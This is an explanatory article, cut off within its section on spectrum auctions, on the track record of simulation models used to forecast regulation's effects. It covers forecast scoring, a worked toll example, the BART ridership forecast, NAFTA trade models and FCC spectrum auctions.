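# The track record of ex ante simulation models used to justify technology regulation

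## What these models are and how a forecast is scored

An ex ante forecast is a prediction of a rule's effects before it comes into force. Governments often produce one with a simulation model, which is a set of equations or a computer program that represents a market or a road network. Analysts run the model once without the proposed rule and once with it. Over the past three decades, regulators have used such models to design radio spectrum auctions, set congestion charges, limit ride-hailing fleets, fix pay floors for app drivers and decide on telecom mergers. An ex post evaluation estimates what the rule changed after it took effect. Comparing the two shows how far the models can be trusted, though few technology rules have both.

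### Why regulators simulate rules

Regulators can seldom test a rule before adopting it. Past data describe how people behaved under the old conditions, which a new toll or auction format changes. In *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) write that a main use of theoretical models is to work out how people might respond to situations and policies that have no historical precedent.

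In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to analyse significant rules, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in its *Circular No. A-4*. OMB rewrote the circular in 2023, then rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Independent regulators, including the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the spectrum auctions, were long exempt from review under the order. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave them until April 21, 2025 to comply.

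In the European Union the equivalent document is an impact assessment, which must set out what each policy option would do, whom it would affect, and how the options compare. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) reports that 16% of the Commission's assessments relied on models from 2003 to 2018, and 25–30% from 2015 onwards, with around 120 different models in use.

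### How analysts build a forecast

Analysts first choose which actors the model contains, what those actors decide and how their decisions affect each other. They fit the model to data from before the rule, change the part that represents the rule, and solve or run the model again. They then report how the result differs from the run without the rule.

*Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026), a study of how competing social norms spread, calculates a policy's effect as the difference between two runs of a model. One run uses the fitted parameters, θ. The other uses θ-pol, which replaces the entries that the policy alters and keeps the rest at their fitted values. Where chance enters the model, analysts also use the same random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random draws) for both runs, as in the experiments of *Economic World Model* (2026), so that the runs differ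 only by the intervention. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the other parameters stay the same, but the new rule may shift them too.

Analysts usually choose between two families of model. One is the equilibrium model, in which the analyst specifies what buyers and firms want, then solves for the prices and quantities at which none of them would change their choice. If the rule changes, everyone in the model chooses again, which makes this approach suitable for rules without precedent. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say it is clear and leaves little room for ad hoc assumptions. They also say it often replaces a varied population with one representative person who reasons perfectly, and so can miss sudden crises, inequality and people's use of rules of thumb.

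An agent-based model is a simulation in which many separate actors follow behavioural rules and the overall result emerges from their interaction. Supply need not match demand. Each value follows from earlier ones, so a household may spend less this month because its income fell last month. This allows realistic behaviour and lets the analyst study a market while it is still adjusting. However, the rules can look arbitrary, and with enough of them a modeller can reproduce a familiar pattern for the wrong reasons. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which includes a simulated market of this kind, states that emergent patterns alone do not validate a model, and deliberately omits external validation of its own market.

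### A worked example: a $9 toll

Suppose 100,000 cars a day enter a city's central zone, and each trip costs the driver $30, counting fuel, parking and the value of the time spent. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here traffic falls 0.5% for each 1% rise in the cost of a trip, so the elasticity is −0.5. The city proposes a $9 toll, which would raise that cost by 30%. The toll alone would therefore cut traffic by 15%, to 85,000 cars.

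But emptier streets are faster, and faster streets draw some drivers back. Say that each 1% less traffic saves every remaining driver $0.20 of time. Call the percentage cut in traffic x. The cost of a trip then rises by 9 − 0.20x dollars instead of 9, and the cut has to be consistent with the cost that it helps to produce:

x = 0.5 × 100 × (9 − 0.20x) / 30

x = 15 − x/3

x = 11.25

If traffic falls by 11.25%, each driver saves time worth $2.25, and the trip costs $6.75, or 22.5%, more than before. Half of that percentage is 11.25%, which matches the cut in traffic, so nobody wants to change their choice, and 88,750 cars enter the zone.

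An analyst who ignores the feedback overstates the cut in traffic by a third. The analyst also estimates daily revenue at $765,000 instead of $798,750 and leaves out the $2.25 worth of time that each remaining driver saves, which may be the main reason for the toll.

The agent-based version of the same city simulates drivers who decide each morning whether to drive based on yesterday's traffic. On the first day 15% stay away. On the second, some return because the streets were emptier, and the cut in traffic shrinks to 10%. It then goes to 11.7%, 11.1% and 11.3%, and settles at 11.25%, which is the only figure the equilibrium model gives. The two models can also give different outcomes. If each 1% less traffic saved $0.60 instead of $0.20, the equilibrium cut would be 7.5%, while the simulated drivers would alternate daily between a 15% cut and none. Real drivers would presumably learn, and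 the modeller also has to assume how fast.

The forecast also depends on how the model applies the elasticity. The algebra above treats the response as a straight line. If the 0.5% instead compounds with each further 1% of cost, the cut for the same city is 12.3% without the feedback and about 10% with it.

### Two meanings of calibration

Parameter calibration means setting a model's numbers so that it reproduces data from before the rule. In the toll example, these numbers are 0.5 and $0.20. Some parameters come straight from data, earlier studies or expert judgement. For the rest, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe sampling many candidate values, choosing summary statistics for comparing simulated with real data, combining the mismatches into a single loss, and using that loss to select the values. They consider the choice of summary statistics crucial because it strongly affects which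 parameters can be determined from the data, and they say it is often neglected. They also point out that calibration, strictly, means looking for a value that makes the model match the data, whether or not that value is correct.

Suppose the city once raised parking fees by $9 and traffic fell by 11.25%. A model with an elasticity of −0.5 reproduces this exactly if it counts the time drivers save when traffic moves faster, and so does a model with an elasticity of −0.375 that ignores the time saving. Both forecast an 11.25% cut for a $9 toll. But if the city also removes enough road space that traffic moves no faster than before, the first model forecasts a 15% cut while the second still forecasts 11.25%, and the parking data can't show which forecast is right.

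Past data can also mislead because earlier policies were themselves responses to events, as Balke and Pearl describe in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013). If cities raise parking fees when traffic is growing, the raw data will make the fees look less effective than they are.

Forecast calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated probabilities or ranges match the observed frequency of outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) gives the standard informal definition, which goes back to Dawid (1982). It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster put the chance of rain near 30%. For ranges, in the terms of *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), about 50% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 50% intervals and about 90% inside the 90% intervals.

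Testing whether forecasts are calibrated requires stated probabilities and many outcomes. Most policy models supply a single number, or low, central and high scenarios without probabilities, and each rule takes effect only once. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, states that point forecasts cannot produce calibrated probabilities. For most policy models, then, nobody can compute forecast calibration in the strict sense. When an agency describes its model as calibrated, it means that the model fits past data.

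Some analysts do attach probabilities. The European Commission recommends giving each uncertain input a probability distribution and running the model many times on random draws from them. Its toolbox gives the example of a chemical accident model, in which the cost lies between €2 billion and €20 billion with 95% confidence, and the stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance. These probabilities are only as good as the input distributions, and they assume the model's structure is correct. In the toll example, varying the elasticity from −0.3 to −0.8 produces cuts from 7.5% to 15.7%, but every run still assumes a straight line.

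### Five ways to score a forecast

Agencies have no settled standard for judging their own analyses. In *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, Harrington and Morgenstern found the criteria poorly established in the literature and named the accuracy of the predictions as one important basis for judgment. An evaluator can still check a forecast that gives no probabilities.

The crudest test of a forecast is whether the outcome moved in the direction the model predicted. This is a weak test for a toll, since almost any model predicts that traffic will fall when driving costs more. It is more informative when there are forces pushing in both directions, as in a merger that lowers the firms' costs but also removes a competitor.

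The forecast ratio measures how accurately a model predicted the size of an effect. It is the predicted effect divided by the measured effect, so a perfect forecast has a ratio of 1. If evaluators measure a 9% fall in traffic, the forecast of 11.25% has a ratio of 1.25, and the one that ignored the feedback has a ratio of 1.67. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reports that studies of compliance costs commonly count a forecast as accurate if it is within 25% of the later estimate.

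Simpson argued that averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of 10 for each of two rules, and the costs turn out to be 5 and 15. The forecasts are right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the agency appears to overestimate by a third. Counting how often forecasts are too high can also mislead. If nine rules cost 8 each and a tenth costs 28, a forecast of 10 for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson therefore regressed the forecasts on the later estimates. Unbiased forecasts should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one, and Simpson could not reject that hypothesis. With only 18 pairs, this is weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased. Simpson interpreted the results as pointing more to inaccuracy than to bias in either direction.

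A single ratio can also hide two errors. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Yet for the rules of the two main US agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution abated were too high about as often as too low. Much of the excess in total cost arose because the rules achieved smaller reductions than the agencies had forecast, so the agencies may have overstated the benefits too. For a toll, the equivalent of separating unit cost from quantity is to score traffic and revenue separately.

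How a model ranks the policy options is closest to what a regulator decides. If a model predicts twice the true effect for every option, the most effective option still ranks first, but small errors can reverse the order of two options with similar effects. The Commission gives this possible change in order as a reason to quantify uncertainty.

Side effects are consequences outside the rule's target, such as extra traffic on roads around the zone or lower earnings for taxi drivers. An evaluator should count both the side effects the forecast missed and those it predicted that never appeared. The Commission advises its staff that impacts nobody can measure afterwards are often not worth considering beforehand.

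The last check is whether the outcome fell inside the published range. One hit proves little, because a range as wide as "between 0% and 50% less traffic" will nearly always contain the outcome. Evaluators should therefore report the width of the range with the result. Hits become informative when evaluators pool them over a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to judge a new forecast. If the outcome fell inside the official range for only 6 of 20 earlier tolls, a reader has good reason to widen the range for the next one.

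### The measured effect is also an estimate

All five scores treat the measured effect as the truth, but it is also an estimate. It depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule, and evaluators can only estimate that. Suppose that one year after the toll begins, the city counts 92,000 cars, 8% fewer than before. If traffic would otherwise have stayed flat, the toll cut it by 8% and the forecast ratio is 1.41. If traffic would have grown to 104,000, the toll cut it by 11.5% and the ratio is 0.98.

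Evaluators usually estimate the counterfactual from a control group of people or places that the rule did not affect but that are otherwise as similar as possible to those it did. The Commission notes that a regulation often applies to everyone, which leaves no such group. Evaluators can then compare those whom the rule affected heavily with those whom it affected lightly, assuming that greater exposure produces a larger effect. Comparing individuals can also misstate the overall effect. For example, a training scheme may help participants find jobs that others would have had, so the comparison shows a gain even though the unemployment rate does not change.

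Uncertainty in the measured effect carries over into the score. If the measured cut is 9%, plus or minus three percentage points, the ratio of an 11.25% forecast to the actual cut could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.88, so the forecast could have been nearly right or almost double the actual cut.

The rule that takes effect may also differ from the one analysts modelled. Harrington and colleagues list this as one reason forecast and actual costs differ. A city that modelled a $9 toll but enacted a $6 one with exemptions for taxis has no measured effect of the $9 toll to compare with the 11.25% forecast. An evaluator can rerun the old model with the enacted toll, which tests the model, or score the original forecast, which tests the information politicians had when they voted.

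When a forecast persuades a government to drop a proposed rule, there is no outcome to compare it with, which skews the record of the forecasts that can be checked. The effects of many adopted rules are not measured either. Harrington and colleagues observed in 1999 that US agencies had neither a legal mandate nor a bureaucratic incentive to look back, and that the results might embarrass them. Simpson started with scores of published comparisons but could assemble only 18 usable pairs of forecast and outcome.

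## Rail ridership and NAFTA: early tests of policy models, 1973 to 2005

Few forecasts can be checked against an outcome, so two old cases have strongly influenced what economists think of policy models. Economists usually describe a forecast of how many Californians would commute on a new railway as a success and a set of forecasts for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) as a failure, but both judgments need qualifying.

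### How the rail forecast worked

Around 1970 most transport planners used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), the Berkeley economist Daniel McFadden recalled thinking these models too coarse to predict the effects of rerouting a bus line or opening a railway. In 1971 he proposed modelling the choices of individual travellers instead. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco, was a hard test because no commuter there had yet been able to choose it.

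McFadden's approach, now known as discrete choice, gives each option a score, its utility, and assumes that a traveller takes the option with the highest one. The utility of option i has two parts, Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ. The analyst calculates V from travel times, costs and the traveller's circumstances. The random part, ε, stands for tastes, habits and anything else the analyst has not measured. Since the analyst cannot see ε, the model yields probabilities. If the random parts are independent of each other and all follow the same bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), those probabilities take the logit form:

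P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

Kenneth Train, who worked on McFadden's project, fitted such a model to 771 workers whom the team had surveyed before BART opened. Train (1977) reports in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* that 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. Each extra minute of walking lowered V by 0.0689, and each extra minute on the bus lowered it by 0.0259. Ten more minutes of walking therefore roughly halved the odds of taking the bus rather than any other option, because exp(−0.689) is about 0.5.

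These coefficients apply to minutes and dollars, so an analyst can calculate V for a train that nobody has ridden. Comfort, safety and other unmeasured features are harder to account for. For BART, Train used the same allowance for these features as for the bus, matching BART trips that began on foot with bus trips that began on foot, and likewise for trips that began by car.

The logit formula also keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options the same, whatever else is available. This makes it possible to add a new option, but it can distort the result. If a commuter has a 75% chance of driving and a 25% chance of taking the bus, adding a train that scores exactly as well as the bus changes the probabilities to 60% for the car and 20% each for bus and train. Public transport's share rises from 25% to 40% even though the train is no better than the bus. If commuters regard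 the two as near substitutes, the true share would be barely above 25%. Competition economists faced the same problem when they built merger simulations on logit demand.

### What the model predicted and what commuters did

The official forecast had BART carrying about 15% of work trips. By McFadden's account, his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. This account made discrete choice models famous, but only one of the two comparisons in Train's paper shows such a close match.

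| Way of getting to work (% of workers) | Predicted, all options | Observed | Predicted, without walking to BART | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
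| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| *All BART* | *12.3* | *6.8* | *6.3* | *6.2* |

With every option included, the model predicted that 12.3% of the workers would use BART, and 6.8% did, a forecast ratio of 1.8. Nearly all the error came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station. The shares imply a sample of 635 workers, so the model predicted about 48 walkers and the survey found four. Train then removed those four people from the sample, deleted the option for everyone else and recalculated the shares. The predicted BART share was then 6.3%, against an actual 6.2%. These figures and those for cars and buses match the ones in McFadden's later article to one decimal place.

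The famous result therefore assumes that nobody walked to BART, an assumption the researchers added after seeing that almost nobody did. It still shows that the model predicted the rest of the market fairly well, including people who drove to the station. But a planner in 1972 would not have known which option to delete, and the complete model's forecast of 12.3% was closer to the official 15% than to the outcome. The near-perfect match is also partly luck, since only 43 people in the sample used BART and sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way.

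Some of the other errors would have mattered to a planner as much as the BART share. The complete model put the share of workers using public transport at 25.9%, when it was 18.9%, and so overstated how many people would give up driving. McFadden conceded that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk. The coefficients date from before BART opened, but Train applied them to workers surveyed afterwards, with travel times calculated for 1975. This tests the model's account of behaviour, but not a ridership figure that somebody committed to in advance.

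Train looked at three explanations for the misses. One was the property just described, by which a new option draws too evenly on the old ones. This explains part of the error at most, because two alternative models, in which commuters first choose between car and public transport and then between bus and train, still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. Another explanation was that walking to BART had some drawback that walking to a bus lacked. When Train refitted the model to data from after the opening, commuters did rate walking to BART significantly lower than the measured times and costs implied, though the tests could not show why.

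The remaining explanation was a mistake in the inputs. Analysts had built the 1975 bus network by removing lines that did not exist yet from the network planned for 1980, but they left the walking times as short as if those lines were running. In the data, the average walk to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample, although the service had hardly changed. This mistake probably explains much of the overprediction for buses. Train called these conclusions tentative.

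### How economists forecast NAFTA

NAFTA took effect in 1994 and removed most trade barriers between the United States, Canada and Mexico in stages. Economists had forecast its effects with computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which cover every industry in an economy at once. Analysts have since applied CGE models to AI rules.

To build a computable general equilibrium model, economists start from a single year's national accounts, which record what households, firms, governments and foreigners bought from each other. They choose formulas for how buyers and firms behave, and take the elasticities from other studies or assume them. They then calibrate the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces that year's accounts exactly, which it will do even if the elasticities are wrong. To forecast the effects of a trade agreement, they remove the tariffs from the model and solve it again.

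Most of the NAFTA models used the Armington assumption, by which buyers treat the same good from two countries as two different products. In simplified form:

imports / domestic goods = k × (domestic price / import price)^σ

The accounts determine k, but the analyst chooses σ, and that choice greatly affects the predictions. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, put Mexico's average barrier on manufactured goods before NAFTA at 31.4%, a little over half of it from quotas, licences and other non-tariff measures. Removing that barrier multiplies the ratio of imports to domestic goods by 2.3 if σ is 3 and by 8.9 if σ is 8, before wages and other prices adjust. If a country imported none of a product in the base year, k is zero, and the model predicts no imports of it after any tariff cut.

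### Kehoe's evaluation

Timothy Kehoe, a Minnesota economist who had built trade models, checked the forecasts of three prominent models of NAFTA. Brown, Deardorff and Stern's model covered all three countries and allowed for imperfect competition in some industries, Cox and Harris's focused on Canada, and Horacio Sobarzo's modeled Mexico. Kehoe (2003) concluded in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* that they had drastically underestimated the growth in North American trade and missed much of the variation between industries. His evaluation appeared in a book in 2005 and became the standard reference.

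The size of the errors is clearest in the Brown, Deardorff and Stern forecasts, which Fox and colleagues later compared with data for 1989 to 2008.

| Total trade relative to GDP (% change) | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 4.3 | 66.7 |
| Canadian imports | 4.2 | 58.2 |
| Mexican exports | 50.8 | 120.3 |
| Mexican imports | 34.0 | 64.2 |
| US exports | 2.9 | 39.2 |
| US imports | 2.3 | 46.2 |

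The model got the order of the countries roughly right, with Mexico's trade changing most, and the correlation between forecast and actual changes across the six rows is 0.86. But its forecasts for the United States and Canada were at most about a fifteenth of the actual changes.

Correlation is a generous measure, because a model that predicted exactly a tenth of every change would score a perfect 1. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, therefore also fitted the line

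actual change = a + b × predicted change

A model that gets the average right has an a of 0, and one that gets the differences between industries right has a b of 1. Sobarzo's forecasts for Mexican imports from Canada and the United States between 1989 and 2009 had an a of 104, a b of −0.77 and a correlation of −0.12 with the actual changes. The forecasts for 21 industries ranged from −11.6% to 20.7%. Tobacco had the steepest forecast fall, but its imports rose by 576%. The model predicted falls in nine industries, of which only petroleum had one. In a later talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe reported that the correlations averaged about zero across the models presented at a 1992 conference of the US International Trade Commission, a federal trade agency.

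### Goods that countries had hardly traded

Kehoe's explanation starts from the constant k. An Armington model estimates a country's strengths from what it exports while trade barriers are still up. Kehoe and Kim Ruhl studied 1,900 pairs of countries and found that trade after liberalisation grew disproportionately in products that the two countries had traded little or not at all. In 1989, about six products made up the top tenth of Canada's exports to Mexico by value, and some 1,326 made up the bottom tenth, which Kehoe calls the least-traded products.

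Kehoe, Ruhl and Jack Rossbach then forecast trade growth using only the share of each industry's trade that was in least-traded products before the agreement. For Mexican imports, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with actual growth, compared with −0.12 for Sobarzo's. For metal products, their method predicted growth of 90.9% and Sobarzo's model predicted 9.5%, while actual growth was 94.8%. The correlation was weaker elsewhere, as low as 0.19 for Mexican exports to the United States. Kehoe admits that the method has no theoretical basis.

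The explanation accounts better for which industries grew than for why total trade grew so much. In his own work with Ruhl, Kehoe attributes only 10% of trade growth among the NAFTA countries to goods of this kind, so something else must account for most of the shortfall. He also argued that the models lacked any mechanism for changes in productivity, which they would need to forecast national output.

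### Were the forecasts as bad as they look?

The actual changes above cover about two decades and include the effects of events other than NAFTA. Canada and the United States were carrying out an earlier trade agreement, Mexico had already begun to open its economy, and the peso collapsed within a year of NAFTA's start. Dividing the predicted changes by the actual ones therefore does not give a forecast ratio.

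US trade with other countries offers a crude counterfactual. According to *A Decomposition of North American Trade Growth since NAFTA*, US trade with Mexico grew by 141% in real terms after 1993, while US trade with the rest of the world grew by 43%. Trade with Mexico therefore ended up about 69% higher than if it had grown at the slower rate. That still exceeds the growth Brown, Deardorff and Stern forecast for Mexico's total trade, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. This comparison may overstate NAFTA's effect, because some Mexican goods presumably replaced goods from elsewhere.

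Defenders of the models also point out that politicians cared more about incomes than about trade volumes. Kehoe and Kehoe, in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, summarised four teams' forecasts as a gain in economic welfare worth 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and nothing noticeable for Canada. Burfisher, Robinson and Thierfelder, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, later judged the mainstream forecasts "basically correct", with small gains for the United States and relatively large ones for Mexico. This is a fair verdict on the public debate, in which some people predicted huge job gains or losses, but it is a weak test of the models. Almost any model that predicted a small effect would have passed, because nobody can distinguish a gain of 0.1% of GDP from years of ordinary growth.

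Kehoe's favourite counterexample is Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986 and replaced a complicated set of indirect taxes with a value-added tax. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1994) compared the results of a model they had helped to build in 1985–86 with data published since. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the main items of public finance was 0.99, although the model used no information except the reform itself. It overstated the rise in indirect taxes, at 3.3% of GDP against an actual 2.4%, but the forecast was still accurate enough for a finance ministry to use.

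For consumer prices, Kehoe's figures show that the model's changes had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual ones when it included only the reform, 0.87 when it included only the other shocks of 1986, and 0.94 with both. Transport prices, for example, fell by 4.0% in a year when oil prices collapsed, while the model with the reform alone predicted a 2.6% rise. The 0.94 is good evidence that the model represents the economy sensibly, but the version available to the government in 1985 included only the reform. Spain was also an easier test of the part that failed for NAFTA, because trade reform was secondary to the tax change.

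### Reruns on old data

Fox and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission asked whether newer models would have done better. They tested GTAP, a widely used CGE model that also relies on the Armington assumption, and a model based on work by Eaton and Kortum, in which producers within an industry differ in productivity. They fitted both mainly to data from around 1990, simulated removing the barriers between the NAFTA countries, and compared the results with the actual changes by 2008 in each country's share of its partners' imports.

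Across 32 trade flows, the correlation with the actual changes was 0.95 for the Eaton–Kortum model and 0.86 for GTAP, compared with 0.31 for the original Brown, Deardorff and Stern forecasts. This weakens the defence that other events made the pattern of trade unpredictable, since the same events affected the trade flows that the newer models predicted. It also complicates Kehoe's diagnosis, because GTAP also uses the Armington assumption and still predicted most of the pattern. Kehoe had doubted that models like Eaton and Kortum's would help much, since they behave much like Armington models. The better data on barriers and the different elasticities may have mattered more than the structure of the models, but Fox and colleagues had not yet rebuilt the older model to test this.

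The elasticities changed the size of the forecasts. The table gives the change in Mexico's share of US imports for four of the eight industries.

| % change in Mexico's share | 1992 forecast | GTAP, σ = 3 | GTAP, standard | GTAP, σ = 8 | Eaton–Kortum | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 46 | 61 | 168 | 107 | 82 |
| Textiles | 15 | 70 | 176 | 292 | 338 | 292 |
| Chemicals | −6 | 36 | 35 | 131 | 74 | 46 |
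| Machinery | 42 | 36 | 81 | 128 | 129 | 141 |

With σ at 8, GTAP's forecast is exactly right for textiles but almost three times too high for chemicals. With the standard values, it is close for chemicals but far too low for textiles. All three settings have correlations between 0.83 and 0.90, so the choice hardly affects which flows are forecast to grow most, but it can change the forecast for one industry by a factor of four. An official in 1992 would have had to choose a setting without knowing the actual outcomes in the last column.

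The researchers tried to use old data, but these reruns are not ex ante forecasts. Their estimates of non-tariff barriers date from 1999–2001 because no earlier ones were available, and they say this probably made the predicted growth too small. Eaton and Kortum did not publish their model, or the value of 8, until 2002. As with the walkers to BART, the headline correlation also leaves out the cases the models predicted worst. Its 32 flows exclude trade between Canada and Mexico, where every model did badly. Excluding that trade is defensible because it was only about 1% of the NAFTA total, but it started from very low levels, where Kehoe's argument suggests the models would do poorly.

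A rerun can still show that a model's structure, given reasonable inputs, reproduces what happened. The 1992 forecasts could not meet even that standard. But a rerun leaves out the modellers' uncertainty at the time about which model, elasticities and barrier estimates to use. This uncertainty was large for NAFTA. A stricter test requires researchers to publish their predictions before the results are known. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl moved in that direction in 2014, when they published industry-by-industry predictions for the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, two years after it took effect.

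## Spectrum auctions: forecasts and results, 1994 to 2017

Spectrum auctions come close to a strict test of ex ante forecasts, because officials and analysts publish revenue forecasts before bidding starts and the total is public when it ends. Nobody has to estimate a counterfactual, since the government would have collected nothing without a sale. Economists' predictions of how the auction rules would work have held up much better than forecasts of what bidders would pay.

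### The format of 1994

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to give radio licences away, first through hearings and later by lottery. When Congress authorised auctions in 1993, the FCC needed an auction format for licences whose values depended on one another. A phone company might want the Boston licence only if it could also get the New York one. If the FCC sold the licences one after another, bidders for Boston would have to guess what New York would cost.

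Economists advising phone companies, among them Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson of Stanford, proposed selling all the licences at once. In each round of their simultaneous ascending auction, bidders can raise the high bid on any licence by at least a set increment. The FCC announces the high bids after each round, and the auction ends when a round passes with no new bids. Bidders who stay inactive lose some of their right to bid later, which stops them from waiting to see what others do.

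Theorists expected this format to allocate the licences efficiently under two conditions. The licences have to be substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a bidder want less of another. Bidders also have to bid straightforwardly, by bidding in each round for whichever set of licences would be most profitable at current prices. Milgrom later proved that under these conditions the auction ends close to a competitive equilibrium. The Boston and New York example doesn't meet the first condition, so a bidder who wants both licences may end up paying a high price for one and losing the other.

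Large bidders also have a reason to bid for fewer licences than they want. Suppose the government offers two identical licences, starting at $1 million each. A large bidder values each at $10 million, and a small bidder wants only one, which it values at $6 million. If the large bidder bids for both, the price of each rises to $6 million before the small bidder drops out, and the large bidder makes a profit of $8 million. If it bids for only one, the price stays at $1 million and it makes $9 million. The second licence then goes to the bidder who values it less, and the government collects $2 million instead of $12 million.

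Charles Plott of Caltech tested auction formats in the laboratory, paying volunteers according to how well they bid. Selling the licences simultaneously, rather than in sequence, more often gave them to the bidders who valued them most.

The first FCC auction, in July 1994, fitted both predictions. Bidders paid $617 million for ten nationwide paging licences after 47 rounds, and similar licences sold for similar prices. PageNet, the largest bidder, cut its demand from three large licences to two while the price was still well below what the third was worth to it, because it feared that continuing to bid for three would raise the price of the other two. The resulting loss of efficiency is hard to measure, since bidders rarely reveal what a licence is worth to them.

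### Early revenue forecasts and unpaid bids

In 1993 the White House budget office estimated that licences for the new mobile phone services would raise about $10 billion, which phone company executives thought absurdly high. The first large sale ended in March 1995 at $7 billion, and another reached about $10 billion in 1996. By early 1997 the winning bids totalled roughly $20 billion, about twice the forecast.

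However, the FCC had reserved the 1996 sale for smaller firms and let them pay over ten years. NextWave bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences, paid about a tenth of that and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The two next-largest winners also went bankrupt, and the three accounted for about $7 billion of the $10 billion. The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and auctioned them again in 2001, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences for non-payment.

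Instalments also let firms bid more than they expect licences to be worth, because a firm that pays a tenth up front can keep its licences if they gain value and go bankrupt if they lose it. Without the three bankrupt winners, the total is about $13 billion, which is considerably closer to the 1993 estimate.

In April 2000 Britain sold five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile services. Earlier estimates were typically a few billion pounds, but 13 bidders pushed the total to £22.5 billion. Using the British prices as a guide, the Dutch government forecast almost €10 billion from its own sale of five licences that July, but it raised less than €3 billion. The Netherlands already had five mobile operators, so newcomers had little hope of outbidding them for the five licences, and few took part. Paul Klemperer, an Oxford economist who had helped design the British auction, blamed the Dutch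 result on the use of an ascending auction under those conditions.

### How the incentive auction worked

The FCC's incentive auction of 2016 and 2017 was much more complicated. Mobile carriers wanted frequencies that television stations were using, and they needed the same channels clear across whole regions. More than 2,000 station licences were in the way, and any owner could have held out for a very high price. Congress therefore let the FCC move a station to another channel but not shut it down. Because the FCC could move a station from channel 48 to channel 24, for example, it needed only enough sellers in each area to make room for the remaining stations, so stations had to compete to sell.

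*Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017), by three economists who had worked on the auction, describes how the FCC bought out broadcasters in a reverse auction and sold the freed spectrum to carriers in a forward auction. If the carriers' bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered its clearing target, the amount of spectrum it aimed to free, and started another stage.

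The reverse auction began with a price for each station:

price = clock × volume

The clock price started at $900 per unit of volume, a score that rose with the number of viewers a station reached and the number of other stations it interfered with. The FCC scaled volume so that the highest score was one million. A station with a volume of 100,000 was first offered $90 million. In each round the clock price fell by 5% or $9, whichever was more, so the next offer to this station was $85.5 million.

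Before considering each bid, the FCC's software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already left the auction. If it could, its owner could accept the lower price or exit and keep broadcasting. Otherwise, the price froze at the last offer the owner had accepted, and the FCC would have to buy the station.

An example adapted from *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, by Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, shows how one stage led to the next. The FCC wants to free two of three channels. Stations A, B and C stand in a row. B cannot share a channel with A or C, or use a channel next to C's. In another region, D, E and F all interfere with one another on the same channel. Staying on the air is worth $60 million to A, $50 million to B, $40 million to C, $30 million to D, $20 million to E and $10 million to F. The FCC offers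 all six stations the same falling price.

At $60 million, A exits and takes the remaining channel. B no longer fits, so its price freezes at $60 million. C exits at $40 million, and D exits at $30 million, which freezes E and F at that price. Freeing two channels would cost 60 + 30 + 30 = $120 million. If carriers offer less, the FCC tries to free only one channel, which leaves two for broadcasting. B still does not fit beside A and C, but there is now room for E or F. Their price falls again until E exits at $20 million, which freezes F at that price. The cost is now 60 + 20 = $80 million.

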